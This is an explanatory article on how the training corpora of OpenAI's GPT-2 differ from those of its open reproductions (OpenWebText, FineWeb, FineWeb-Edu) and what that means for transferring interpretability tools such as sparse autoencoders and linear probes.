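# Training-data differences between OpenAI's GPT-2 and its open reproductions, and what they mean for interpretability

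## GPT-2, its open reproductions and the tools trained on its weights

GPT-2 is a family of four language models that OpenAI released in 2019. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, a collection of millions of web pages. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, introduced both the models and the dataset. OpenAI published the models' weights, the numbers set during training, but not WebText. Hugging Face, which now hosts the weights, describes WebText in its *GPT-2* model card as 40 gigabytes of text from pages linked on Reddit. A list of the dataset's top 1,000 web domains is public.

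Several people have since trained the same architecture from scratch on text that anyone can download. Their models are of particular interest to researchers in interpretability, who try to explain what a network does from the activity inside it. Much of their work studies the smallest GPT-2, and a reproduction with a public training corpus would let them check their findings against the training text. How well a reproduction can substitute for GPT-2 depends on how much the training text shapes what a network learns.

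### The small model

The smallest GPT-2 has 124,439,808 parameters, according to *llm.c* (2024), a training program by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. A leading space is part of the token, so "Hello" at the start of a text and "Hello" after a space are separate entries, numbers 15496 and 18435 in an example from Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation. The model looks up each token in a table of vectors, each 768 numbers long, and adds another vector for the token's position. There are 1,024 positions, so the model can handle at most 1,024 tokens at once.

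The sum then passes through 12 layers. In each of them, 12 attention heads first bring in information from earlier tokens, never from later ones, and a small network known as the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each token separately. With x for the vectors and LN for a step that rescales them to a standard size, one layer amounts to:

x ← x + attention(LN(x))

x ← x + MLP(LN(x))

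Both steps add to x rather than overwrite it, so the vector that leaves the last layer is the starting vector plus 24 contributions. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. They often apply their tools to it because every later layer takes its input from it.

To make a prediction, the model normalises the final vector and takes its dot product with each of the 50,257 token vectors in the table it used to look up the input. This reuse is called tied embeddings. The table holds 38.6 million parameters, almost a third of the model, so a variant with separate input and output tables is a noticeably different network.

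Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next:

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token i | all tokens before i)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 in 20 would have a loss of ln 20, or about 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 20, and can be read as the number of equally likely options at each step. Guessing uniformly over GPT-2's vocabulary gives a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of 10.8. Because the loss is an average over a particular text, two models can have the same loss but predict quite different tokens poorly.

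### Dictionaries and probes

In interpretability research, a feature is a property of the input that a model represents, usually as a direction in its activations. The more strongly the property is present, the further the activation vector extends in that direction. Researchers generally think GPT-2 small represents many more properties than it has dimensions (768), which would explain why individual coordinates seldom have a clear meaning.

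A sparse autoencoder is a separate, much simpler network that tries to recover such directions. Someone fits it after the language model has finished training. For a residual-stream vector x it computes:

z = ReLU(Ax + a)

x̂ = Dz + d

The encoder (the matrix A and the vector a) turns 768 numbers into a much longer list z, of perhaps 24,576 entries, and the function ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. The decoder rebuilds x as a weighted sum of the columns of D, each of which is one direction in the residual stream. The set of directions is called a dictionary. Fitting minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the sum of the entries of z. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest few entries. In both cases, a small fraction of the entries are active on any one token. If one entry is active on "Tuesday" and "Friday" and on little else, a researcher will label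 it "days of the week".

That labelling step requires text to search, and fitting the dictionary requires text to run through GPT-2 to collect the activations. Outside OpenAI, the text used for fitting cannot be WebText. A dictionary for OpenAI's weights therefore depends on both the text OpenAI trained the model on and the text the dictionary's maker chose.

A linear probe is a classifier that tests for a property the researcher has chosen in advance. It has the form p = σ(w·x + b), where x is the model's activation vector at a token and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. For example, a researcher could collect the vectors at a thousand tokens inside quotation marks and a thousand outside, then fit w and b to tell them apart. High accuracy on new examples means that a weighted sum of the vector's entries can recover the property, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information.

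### The reproductions

The set best suited to careful comparison came from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Stanford CRFM (2021) trained five small and five medium GPT-2 models on OpenWebText, a public imitation of WebText, for 400,000 steps each, and saved 610 checkpoints per run. Stanford CRFM's *Download Models* page lists the small models as Alias, Battlestar, Caprica, Darkmatter and Expanse. Models of the same size differ only in their random seed, so comparing them gives a seed baseline, the amount of difference to expect between two networks trained on the same data.

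Stanford's models are not quite GPT-2, however. During training, attention scores kept overflowing the 16-bit arithmetic, and the group's remedy was to scale them down by the number of the layer and to do that part of the calculation in 32 bits. The scaling alters the function that the network computes. GPT-2 code without the matching option, which Hugging Face leaves off by default, will produce different activations from the same weights. (The option's documentation credits "Mistral", the name of Stanford's codebase, which has no connection with the French company Mistral AI.)

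Most of the other reproductions come from Karpathy. *nanoGPT* (2022) trains the small model on OpenWebText in about four days on eight A100 GPUs. *build-nanogpt*, the code that accompanies the lecture *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (124M)* (2024), uses FineWeb-Edu, the subset of Hugging Face's web corpus FineWeb that was rated educational. For llm.c, which reproduces the model in C and CUDA, Karpathy used FineWeb itself. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) links to the instructions for a run over 10 billion tokens.

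These programs stay close to GPT-2. The most visible change is that they pad the vocabulary table from 50,257 rows to 50,304, a multiple of 64. The 47 extra rows correspond to no token. In a post that Willison quotes, Karpathy credited the padding with a speed-up of about 25%. nanoGPT also lets users leave out the bias terms, the constants that GPT-2 adds after its matrix multiplications.

Modded-nanogpt only loosely resembles GPT-2. Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, turned the llm.c run into a race to reach a loss of 3.28 (a perplexity of about 26.6) on FineWeb's validation text with eight H100 GPUs. Entrants had cut the time from 45 minutes to three by February 2025, and to 77.34 seconds by June 2026 (Wang, 2026). The rules forbid changes to the data stream but allow changes to the network. Contestants have untied the embeddings, replaced the learned position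 vectors, removed an attention layer and added connections that carry the initial embedding into every block. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists later changes, including the removal of the first MLP. The residual stream of such a network is no longer a plain running sum, as it is in GPT-2.

Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) uses "GPT-2" as a performance grade. To reach it, a model must beat the largest GPT-2's score of 0.256525 on CORE, a measure that covers 22 benchmarks. The models that do so have around 24 to 26 layers. *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (Karpathy, 2026) describes the design. The width is 64 times the number of layers, so a 24-layer model has a residual stream of 1,536 numbers, and a dictionary trained on GPT-2 small will not fit it. A 12-layer nanochat model has a width of 768, so the dictionary would load without an error message, but its output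 would be meaningless.

| Model family | Corpus | Tokens seen | Departures from GPT-2's architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | WebText (unreleased) | Undisclosed | None |
| Stanford CRFM | OpenWebText | 400,000 steps, batch size not stated | Attention scores scaled down by layer number; 32-bit attention arithmetic |
| *nanoGPT* | OpenWebText | README gives about four days on eight A100s, no token count | Padded vocabulary table; optional removal of biases |
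| *build-nanogpt* | FineWeb-Edu | Depends on the run | Padded vocabulary table |
| *llm.c* | FineWeb | 10 billion | Same layers, width, heads and context |
| *Modded-NanoGPT*, February 2025 | FineWeb | 0.73 billion | Rotary positions, untied embeddings, extra skip connections, different activation function, one attention layer fewer |
| *nanochat* | FineWeb-Edu, then NVIDIA's ClimbMix from March 2026 | Grows with depth | Own tokenizer, rotary positions, untied embeddings, sliding-window attention, extra embeddings inside attention |

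Modded-nanogpt and nanochat are not reproductions if the term means a model with GPT-2's architecture, or one close to it, that someone else has trained from random initialisation on different data. The table includes them because their names and advertised GPT-2 results make them easy to mistake for reproductions.

No model in the table differs from the original weights only in its corpus. Training length is the largest unknown. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, Thomas (2026) estimates that the 40 gigabytes of WebText come to about 10 billion tokens and that OpenAI made roughly 42 passes over them, but warns that these numbers are shaky. If they are roughly right, OpenAI trained the original model on some 420 billion tokens, about forty times as many as Karpathy used in his llm.c run. A difference between those two models could therefore come from the text or from the amount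 of training.

A repository's name also doesn't identify the text a given model was trained on. nanoGPT can load OpenAI's weights and continue training from them, and the quick-start commands of llm.c download those weights too. A checkpoint trained from them has WebText in its training data, whatever corpus its owner used afterwards. Models trained from scratch with the same code can differ too. One user's *Model Card for gpt2-124M-edu-fineweb-10B* describes a small GPT-2 trained with llm.c on FineWeb-Edu, whereas Karpathy's own run used FineWeb. In November 2025, according to third-party notes on *nanoGPT* that reproduce his notice, Karpathy marked nanoGPT as "very old and deprecated" and pointed visitors to nanochat, which uses a different tokenizer and a different network from GPT-2.

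### Shared features and working tools

A reproduction can learn the same features as the original weights even if a dictionary or probe fitted to those weights doesn't work on it. Suppose someone shuffled the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 small's residual stream and applied the same shuffle to every weight that reads from or writes to the stream. The shuffled model would give exactly the same output on every text, and by any sensible standard it would have the same features. A dictionary fitted to the unshuffled model would still fail on it, because the directions that represent those features, such as the one for days of the week, would have changed.

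There is no reason to expect two models that start from different random weights to have their coordinates in the same order, so a tool's failure when moved unchanged from one to the other is weak evidence that their features differ. A tool's success can also be misleading. Fine-tuning OpenAI's weights on new text probably preserves most of the original coordinates, so a probe may keep working even though some of the features around it have changed. Its success on the fine-tuned model would be little evidence about a model trained from scratch.

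A matching loss does not settle either point. Thomas trained several GPT-2-style models that had a lower test loss than OpenAI's small model but did worse after the same instruction tuning, so they differed from it in some way that the average loss did not measure.

This matters in practice because people rely heavily on the original weights. Hugging Face counted more than ten million downloads of the small model in a single month. Suppose a dictionary for that model contains an entry that is active only on a stock phrase from the foot of some web page. An obvious guess is that WebText held thousands of copies of that page, but nobody outside OpenAI can search the training text to find out. Researchers can run that search for a model trained on OpenWebText or FineWeb, but the answer would apply to the original weights only if the two models had learned the feature in the same way. Researchers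 could also reuse existing dictionaries and their labels on a model with a searchable corpus, but only if those tools worked there, perhaps after converting between the two models' coordinates.

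## How WebText, OpenWebText and FineWeb were built

Searching a public corpus for the origin of a GPT-2 feature is only useful if the corpus resembles WebText. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, then master's students at Brown University, built OpenWebText in 2019 as a replacement for WebText, working from OpenAI's short description. In Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), Gokaslan attributed the dataset's popularity to OpenAI never having released its own. Hugging Face built FineWeb to train much larger models that score well on benchmarks, not to imitate WebText.

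All three groups chose web pages, extracted the text, discarded non-English and low-quality pages, and removed near-duplicates. OpenAI described the whole process in two paragraphs of the GPT-2 paper. Hugging Face published its code and more than 70 models it had trained to compare alternatives.

### Links and dates

OpenAI used Reddit as a quality filter. Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived the web since 2007, offered far more text, but Radford and colleagues found quality problems when they tried it, including many unintelligible documents. They instead used outbound links on Reddit that had received at least 3 karma, the site's tally of votes, which suggested that other users had found the linked page interesting, educational or funny.

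This produced 45 million links. The version of WebText used for the paper's results excludes links created after December 2017 and contains slightly over 8 million documents. The 45 million may include later links, so the exact share of links that became documents can't be calculated from these two figures. Most links evidently did not yield a document, and OpenAI did not say how many it lost to dead pages, videos, duplicates or its own cleaning. According to its GPT-2 model card, OpenAI also used a blocklist of subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) with sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content, which are not named in the card.

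Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues built OpenWebText from links in Pushshift, a public archive of Reddit posts. *OpenGPT-2* says they took links with "more than 3 up-votes", which, read literally, excludes links with a score of exactly 3 that OpenAI kept. A shorter description in UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Open Web Text Corpus* (2019) gives no vote threshold. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "openwebtext"* shows that each record is a single text field with no address, date or score, so the threshold can't be checked from the files. Neither description mentions a subreddit blocklist, so OpenWebText may contain pages from forums that OpenAI avoided.

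The builders' descriptions don't give a date range either, but the documentation of OpenWebText2, a later successor, gives December 2017 as the end of OpenWebText's coverage. That matches WebText, but the date refers to the Reddit posts. Gokaslan and Cohen presumably downloaded the pages in 2019, because they were replicating a model that OpenAI announced in February of that year. By then some pages had disappeared and others had changed, so the two corpora may contain different text from the same address, and a few OpenWebText pages may mention events from 2018 or 2019.

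OpenAI removed Wikipedia from WebText because other datasets often use it, and the overlap could have complicated testing. Gokaslan and colleagues also removed it from OpenWebText, but could not find out whether their criteria matched OpenAI's. The shorter descriptions of OpenWebText don't mention this removal.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, built FineWeb from 96 Common Crawl snapshots made between 2013 and 2024, without using Reddit votes to select pages. They excluded adult sites with a blocklist of web addresses but did not exclude Wikipedia. Each record includes the page's address and crawl date, so a researcher can trace a phrase to a particular site and year.

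The later snapshots also cover events after WebText's cut-off. A model trained on FineWeb could develop a feature for the Covid-19 pandemic, which GPT-2's original weights cannot have. Recent snapshots probably also contain text written by language models such as ChatGPT, which was released years after WebText was built. Hugging Face counted phrases that ChatGPT uses heavily, such as "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model", in every snapshot. Their frequency stayed roughly level until early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and then rose steeply. The count is only a rough indicator because people write these phrases too.

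### Text extraction

A web page's HTML code contains menus, advertisements and notices as well as the article, and an extractor is a program that tries to pick out the article. OpenAI combined two extractors, Dragnet and Newspaper, but did not explain how. Gokaslan and colleagues used only Newspaper.

Penedo and colleagues ran a third extractor, trafilatura, on the raw HTML. Common Crawl also supplies plain text, but they found too much menu text in it. They trained models on both versions, and trafilatura's text gave clearly better scores. They went on to make most of their decisions by training and comparing models in this way. For each version of the data, they trained two models with different random samples and seeds and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks. The models had 1.71 billion parameters, Llama's architecture and GPT-2's tokenizer, and most were trained on about 28 billion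 tokens.

This procedure selects for benchmark performance. It does not measure similarity to WebText, and some of the changes Penedo and colleagues made to FineWeb probably reduced that similarity.

Extractors differ in small ways that a language model can easily learn. By default, Newspaper separates paragraphs with a blank line, while trafilatura uses only a line break. GPT-2's vocabulary has one token for a single line break and another for two in a row, so the usual paragraph break is probably a different token in OpenWebText than in FineWeb. A dictionary entry that activates on the double break would seldom activate on FineWeb text.

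Extractors may also differ in whether they remove captions, sharing buttons and subscription notices. If one removes a subscription notice from a large news site's pages and another keeps it, the notice could occur thousands of times in one corpus and never in the other.

### Language and quality filters

OpenWebText and FineWeb both used fastText, a small classifier that estimates which language a document is in. Penedo and colleagues kept documents with an English score of at least 0.65 for FineWeb. Gokaslan and colleagues gave no threshold for OpenWebText. According to OpenWebText2's summary, OpenAI also removed non-English pages from WebText as part of its undisclosed cleaning. These filters classify whole documents, so foreign phrases inside English pages remain. Radford and colleagues printed several French examples from WebText, most with an English translation alongside.

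The GPT-2 paper describes the rest of OpenAI's filtering only as "some heuristic based cleaning", so OpenWebText's builders had to devise their own. They dropped documents of fewer than 128 tokens because shorter ones tended to be less coherent.

WebText samples that OpenAI later released allow a rough check on that choice. OpenAI published them in May 2019 to help researchers detect machine-written text, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). The project's description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *gpt-2-output-dataset*, lists 250,000 documents from the WebText test set. Gokaslan and colleagues examined the released documents after building OpenWebText and found lengths from 40 to 1,024 GPT-2 tokens. WebText therefore seems to have kept short documents that OpenWebText excludes, although OpenWebText's 128-token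 minimum counted tokens differently.

The upper limit of 1,024 tokens, which matches GPT-2's maximum input length, is unlikely to apply to WebText as a whole. DagsHub's *openwebtext dataset*, which appears to be a copy of nanoGPT's notes on preparing the data, puts OpenWebText at about 9.04 billion GPT-2 tokens, or one for every 4.4 bytes. At that rate, WebText's 8 million documents, totaling 40 gigabytes, would average about 1,100 tokens each. An average can't exceed the maximum, so OpenAI must have shortened the long documents in the sample or left them out. The sample can show what kinds of pages WebText contained, but it under-represents long documents. It also comes from the test set, so finding a passage there doesn't show that GPT-2 trained on it.

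FineWeb's quality filters are far more elaborate. Penedo and colleagues first applied rules from MassiveText, the corpus used to train DeepMind's Gopher model. These rules check word count, the presence of common function words and the amount of repetition, among other things. Together with the address and language filters, they left about 36 trillion tokens, which deduplication reduced to 20 trillion. Models trained on C4, an older corpus that Google made from a single Common Crawl snapshot, still did better on some benchmarks, so the team turned to C4 next.

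One of C4's filtering rules discards every line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark. It gave the largest improvement of any single rule on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings, but it removed around 30% of the tokens. Penedo and colleagues left it out and adopted C4's other rules, which together removed about 7%. Those rules drop lines that mention JavaScript or cookie policies, and whole documents that are very short or contain placeholder text or a curly bracket.

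The team then designed filters of its own. It calculated more than 50 statistics for a better and a worse version of one snapshot, looked for values that were more common in the worse version, and tested 16 candidate rules by training models. Three survived, each of which removes a document when it meets the condition:

- At most 12% of its lines end in punctuation (10.14% of tokens removed).
- At least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines (12.47%). The paper's own list of tested filters puts this threshold at 1%.
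- At least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters (3.73%).

Together, the rules removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about one percentage point. Hugging Face found more short lists and pages consisting only of layout text, such as "Home" and "Sign up", in what the punctuation rule removed. The rules probably also remove some good pages with short lines, including poems, song lyrics and tables of sports results.

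FineWeb's filters affect program code even more clearly, since they discard any page that contains an opening curly bracket. Penedo and colleagues warn that code is probably scarce in FineWeb. OpenAI described no comparable rule for WebText, so features for matching brackets or recognising programming languages are among those most likely to differ between the original GPT-2 and a model trained on FineWeb.

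Finally, Penedo and colleagues anonymised email addresses and public IP addresses. A model trained on FineWeb is therefore exposed to much less variety in these addresses than one trained on unaltered pages.

### Near-duplicates

Penedo and colleagues cite earlier studies that link removing duplicates to better performance and less memorisation, so the deduplication method could affect which phrases get their own features. OpenAI said that it deduplicated WebText but not how. OpenWebText and FineWeb were deduplicated with MinHash, which finds similar documents without comparing every pair in full.

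FineWeb's version first splits a document into 5-grams, which are all its runs of five consecutive words. The similarity of two documents, A and B, is the number of distinct 5-grams they share divided by the number found in either:

s = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A hash function then assigns an effectively random number to each 5-gram, and the program records the smallest number in each document. The smallest number across both documents is equally likely to belong to any of their 5-grams. The two documents' minimums match exactly when the 5-gram with that number appears in both, so the probability of a match is s.

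Penedo and colleagues used 112 hash functions, divided into 14 buckets of 8. Two documents count as duplicates if all 8 minimums match in at least one bucket. The probability of that follows in four steps:

- All 8 match in a given bucket: s⁸
- At least one differs in that bucket: 1 − s⁸
- No bucket matches completely: (1 − s⁸)¹⁴
- At least one bucket matches completely: 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

At a similarity of 0.5, s⁸ is 1/256, or 0.0039. The chance that all 14 buckets fail is 0.9961¹⁴, or about 0.947, so the method detects the pair only about 5% of the time. Other values are as follows, with the middle column showing how many 5-grams two documents would share if each had 1,000:

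| Similarity | Shared 5-grams | Chance that FineWeb's method matches the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 667 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 750 | 21% |
| 0.7 | 824 | 56% |
| 0.75 | 857 | 77% |
| 0.8 | 889 | 92% |
| 0.85 | 919 | 98.8% |
| 0.9 | 947 | 99.96% |

Gokaslan and colleagues set OpenWebText's similarity threshold at 0.5, and FineWeb's method would keep many of the pairs they aimed to remove. If an editor changes every twentieth word of a 1,000-word article, each change alters five 5-grams, which leaves about 750 of the original 1,000. The two versions then share about 750 of 1,250 distinct 5-grams, a similarity of 0.6. This is above OpenWebText's threshold, but FineWeb's method would miss the pair almost four times out of five.

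The comparison assumes that OpenWebText's 5-grams were also made of words. Its builders didn't say whether they used words or characters. The choice matters because unrelated English texts share many more five-character sequences than five-word sequences. They also didn't publish the number of hash functions, so the sharpness of their cut-off is unknown.

FineWeb's method removes more pages from large groups of similar pages than the table suggests. If document C matches both A and B, all three go into one cluster, even if A and B don't match each other, and the program keeps one document from the cluster at random. A page with 50 near-copies, each with a similarity of 0.5 to it, would have about a 94% chance of matching at least one of them if the matches were independent. FineWeb should therefore remove most pages from a large group built on one template, though lightly edited pairs often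 remain.

None of these deduplication methods removes a stock phrase at the bottom of otherwise different pages. Two unrelated 1,000-word articles with the same 50-word footer have a similarity of only about 0.02, far below either threshold. The footer will stay in the corpus unless the extractor or a line-level filter removes it. OpenAI's undisclosed extraction and cleaning rules may therefore matter more than its undisclosed deduplication for the dictionary entry imagined earlier, which is active only on such a phrase.

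### Duplicates across snapshots

Common Crawl visits many pages repeatedly, so the same page can appear in dozens of snapshots. Penedo and colleagues at first assumed they should remove these repeats too, so they worked backwards from the newest snapshot, deleting any document that matched one in a snapshot already processed. This removed up to 90% of the data in the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens overall. A model trained on 350 billion of those tokens did little better than one trained on text with no deduplication, and much worse than one trained on RefinedWeb, an earlier Common Crawl corpus.

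To find out why, they took a snapshot from late 2013 and separated the roughly 31 billion tokens that this global deduplication had kept from the roughly 460 billion it had removed. They deduplicated the removed text by itself, which left 171 billion tokens, and then trained one model on each part. The model trained on the removed text scored higher. They also inspected both parts and found more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted passages in the text that global deduplication had kept.

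Hugging Face suggests that text with no match in any other snapshot is often worse. A useful page may stay online for years and reappear in later crawls, so the procedure deletes it from the old snapshot, while a page of keyword spam that appears only once stays. A copy of the useful page remains in a newer snapshot, but spam now makes up a larger share of the whole dataset. The experiment supports this explanation for one old snapshot, where the effect should be close to its strongest, but the team did not repeat the comparison on a recent one.

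The FineWeb team then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and raised the benchmark scores to RefinedWeb's level. They also tried four lighter ways of removing repeats between snapshots, but all of them lowered the scores. One kept a single document per web address, which left only 5.6 trillion tokens. The 20-trillion-token corpus therefore had about three and a half times as much text as it would have had with one version of each address.

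A small model's training data would contain few of these repeats. Hugging Face simulated an extreme case with 100 identical snapshots of 200 billion tokens each. In a random sample of 1 billion tokens, almost every document was unique. By the same arithmetic, only about one document in twenty would have a second copy in a sample of 10 billion tokens, the amount Karpathy used in his llm.c run. By Thomas's rough estimate, the original GPT-2 was trained on every WebText document about 42 times. The number of passes probably accounts for far more of the difference in repeated text between GPT-2 and Karpathy's model than the deduplication method does.

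### FineWeb-Edu

FineWeb-Edu, the corpus used by build-nanogpt, was made by filtering FineWeb once more. Penedo and colleagues had Meta's language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct score 460,000 FineWeb pages for educational value from 0 to 5. Under the prompt's criteria, a page earned points one at a time, from the first for some basic relevance to education to the last for outstanding suitability for teaching. The criteria focused on primary and grade-school teaching because the team wanted to avoid favouring highly technical pages such as abstracts of research papers.

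Running such a large model on all of FineWeb would have been expensive, so the team used 410,000 of the scores to train a linear regression on the output of Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, a small network that turns a document into a vector. The regression is in effect a linear probe on that network. The team rounded its predictions to whole numbers and kept documents that scored at least 3. On 50,000 further pages, the classifier identified those that Llama had scored at least 3 with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 82%. This figure measures agreement with Llama rather than with teachers.

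The filter removed 92% of FineWeb and left 1.3 trillion tokens. Penedo and colleagues grouped 50,000 documents from each corpus by subject and found that education and history took up a larger share of FineWeb-Edu than of FineWeb, while business, entertainment and travel took up a smaller one. Those shifts make FineWeb-Edu a poor substitute for WebText, which was built from links that Reddit users could upvote just because the page was funny. FineWeb-Edu probably gives a model fewer chances to learn features for celebrity news, hotel reviews or jokes, and more chances to learn features for the conventions of textbooks.

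Hugging Face found that higher thresholds improved scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning but considerably worsened performance on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense. It also released a larger version with a minimum score of 2, which contains 5.4 trillion tokens. If a model card lists only "FineWeb-Edu" as the training data, readers may therefore be unsure which version was used.

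### The three pipelines compared

OpenWebText is almost the same size as WebText. OpenAI announced that WebText had 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, and OpenWebText has 39.8 gigabytes from 8,013,769. The similar sizes are not evidence that the two contain the same documents, because OpenWebText's builders used different extraction software, their own length limit and their own deduplication settings. FineWeb, at 15 trillion tokens, is about 1,700 times as large as OpenWebText. The FineWeb column below describes the 2024 release, to which Hugging Face planned to add new snapshots.

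| Step | WebText | OpenWebText | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of pages | Reddit links with at least 3 karma | Reddit links with "more than 3 up-votes"; some descriptions give no threshold | 96 Common Crawl snapshots |
| Excluded sources | Wikipedia; some subreddits (*list undisclosed*) | Wikipedia; no subreddit blocklist described | Adult sites on an address blocklist |
| Dates | Links up to December 2017; *download dates undisclosed* | Links up to December 2017; pages probably downloaded in 2019 | Pages crawled from 2013 to 2024 |
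| Text extraction | Dragnet and Newspaper; *method of combining them undisclosed* | Newspaper | trafilatura |
| Language filter | Non-English pages removed; *method undisclosed* | fastText, threshold not given | fastText, English score of at least 0.65 |
| Quality filter | "Heuristic based cleaning"; *rules undisclosed* | At least 128 tokens | MassiveText rules, C4 rules except terminal punctuation, three custom rules |
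| Deduplication | *Method and threshold undisclosed* | 5-gram similarity above 0.5, across the whole corpus | MinHash aimed at similarity of 0.75 or more, within each snapshot only |
| Final size | Slightly over 8 million documents, 40 GB; *token count undisclosed* | 8,013,769 documents, 39.8 GB, 9.04 billion tokens | 15 trillion tokens, 44 TB |
| Available to the public | 250,000 test documents and a list of the top 1,000 domains; *training text undisclosed* | Full text, without addresses or dates | Full text, with addresses and crawl dates |

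## What measurements of the corpora found

The builders' descriptions don't show how similar the finished texts are. At least one outside group had access to WebText and could check. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), a study of why language models produce offensive text, compared WebText with OpenWebText.

### Shared documents

At least 2.3 million WebText documents, about 29%, also appear in OpenWebText. The comparison behind this count reduced each document to the set of its five-character runs, used MinHash to pick out likely pairs, and then calculated each pair's exact similarity, with 0.9 as the threshold for a match.

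Unrelated English texts share many five-character sequences, but hardly ever nine-tenths of them, so nearly all these matches must be genuine. But the method probably missed many other shared pages. MinHash fails to detect some similar pairs, which then never reach the exact comparison. A threshold of 0.9 is also strict for two copies of a page that different software extracted at different times. If OpenWebText's copy has 3,000 distinct sequences and WebText's copy has the same ones plus another 334, their similarity is 3,000/3,334, just under 0.9. Sixty or seventy words of captions and subscription notices could add that many sequences.

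The 29% is therefore a minimum. The remaining WebText documents could be mostly different pages, or mostly slightly different versions of the same pages. Gehman and colleagues also describe the links as coming from different but overlapping periods. They give no dates, but their description would fit the shared end date of December 2017 if the two collections started at different times.

Document overlap matters most when looking for a particular document that GPT-2 was trained on. It is a poor guide to whether two models will learn the same features, because two random halves of WebText would share almost no documents but have the same mix of subjects, styles and layouts.

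### Size, duplicates and web domains

Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's in My Big Data?*, took the same measurements of ten corpora, including OpenWebText but not WebText. They counted 8,005,939 documents in OpenWebText, 7,830 fewer than its builders reported. Sharoff (2020), in *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora*, counted about 8.65 million texts and 8.7 billion words in OpenWebText, about 640,000 texts more than the builders reported. Studies of "OpenWebText" may therefore not all have used the same files.

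In Elazar and colleagues' copy, the median document has 634 tokens (roughly words and punctuation marks, not GPT-2's tokens) and 3,185 characters. The shortest has 128 tokens, the minimum the builders set, and the longest has 95,139. No two documents are identical.

Document lengths provide a rough check for near-duplicates, which a search for identical documents misses. Pages generated from one template often have the same length, which produces a spike in the length distribution. C4 has several such spikes, one from a website for looking up the owners of phone numbers. OpenWebText has only one, at exactly 100,000 characters, because its builders cut longer documents into pieces of that size. OpenWebText therefore seems to have no very large groups of template pages, although this check would miss small groups and templates that produce pages of varying length. The cutting may also have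 hidden some overlap with WebText, because none of the pieces would match if OpenAI left those long documents whole.

Elazar and colleagues also estimated that OpenWebText contains 364,000 email addresses, about one for every 21,000 tokens. Anonymising email addresses, as FineWeb does, therefore changes only a small part of a typical web corpus.

They published no count of web domains for OpenWebText because their copy had no URLs. The copy that Gehman and colleagues used included them, and almost all of its most common domains were news sites. Anyone with those URLs could compare their domains with OpenAI's public list of WebText's top 1,000 domains to see whether the two corpora draw on the same sites, even where individual documents did not match.

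### Toxic text

Gehman and colleagues scored both corpora with Perspective API, a commercial classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites. It scores text from 0 to 1 on each of several labels, and they counted a document under a label if its score was at least 0.5. Three of them also judged 100 OpenWebText documents themselves and found 88% agreement with the toxicity scores. However, the classifier has known biases and tends to give scores that are too high to text in African American English and text that mentions minorities.

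| Perspective label | What it covers | WebText | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Rude or disrespectful text | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| Severe toxicity | Very hateful or aggressive text | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| Insult | Negative remarks about a person or group | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Profanity | Swearing and obscenity | 4.1% | 2.5% |
| Sexual | Sexual acts, body parts | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Identity attack | Hatred of someone for their identity | 5.0% | 5.5% |
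| Threat | Intention to harm | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Flirtation | Chat-up lines, innuendo | 4.3% | 7.9% |

WebText has twice OpenWebText's rate on the main label, but OpenWebText has the higher rate for identity attacks, threats and flirtation.

The result for the main label is puzzling because OpenAI blocked links from offensive subreddits, whereas OpenWebText's builders don't mention doing so. Gehman and colleagues noted this but did not explain it. The blocklist may have had little effect, since a page linked from a blocked subreddit could still enter WebText through a link elsewhere on Reddit. WebText also seems to contain documents too short to be included in OpenWebText, and a single insult probably counts for more in a short text.

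The table suggests another possibility, which is that about 4% of WebText may consist of odd documents, such as garbled or repetitive pages, that score high on every label. All eight WebText rates lie between 4.1% and 5.0%, although the labels cover very different things. In OpenWebText, severe toxicity is a third less common than toxicity, as expected of a stricter label, but in WebText the two are almost equally common.

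A perplexity measurement in the same paper fits this idea. GPT-2 small had a perplexity of 18.04 on a WebText test set but 20.25 on a non-toxic subset of it. The text outside the subset must have been easier to predict on average, and it may have been so because it was repetitive. Gehman and colleagues did not say how they chose the subset, so this explanation is a guess.

The paper also examined where the documents came from. WebText has no page addresses, so the paper used OpenWebText's and applied the results to the documents found in both corpora. Based on published ratings of news sites, less reliable sites tended to have a larger share of toxic documents (rank correlation −0.35). At least 272,000 of the shared documents came from sites with low or mixed reliability. The paper gives this as 12% of the shared documents that had a rating. But 272,000 is 12% of about 2.3 million, which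 is the entire overlap, so the share among rated documents is probably higher.

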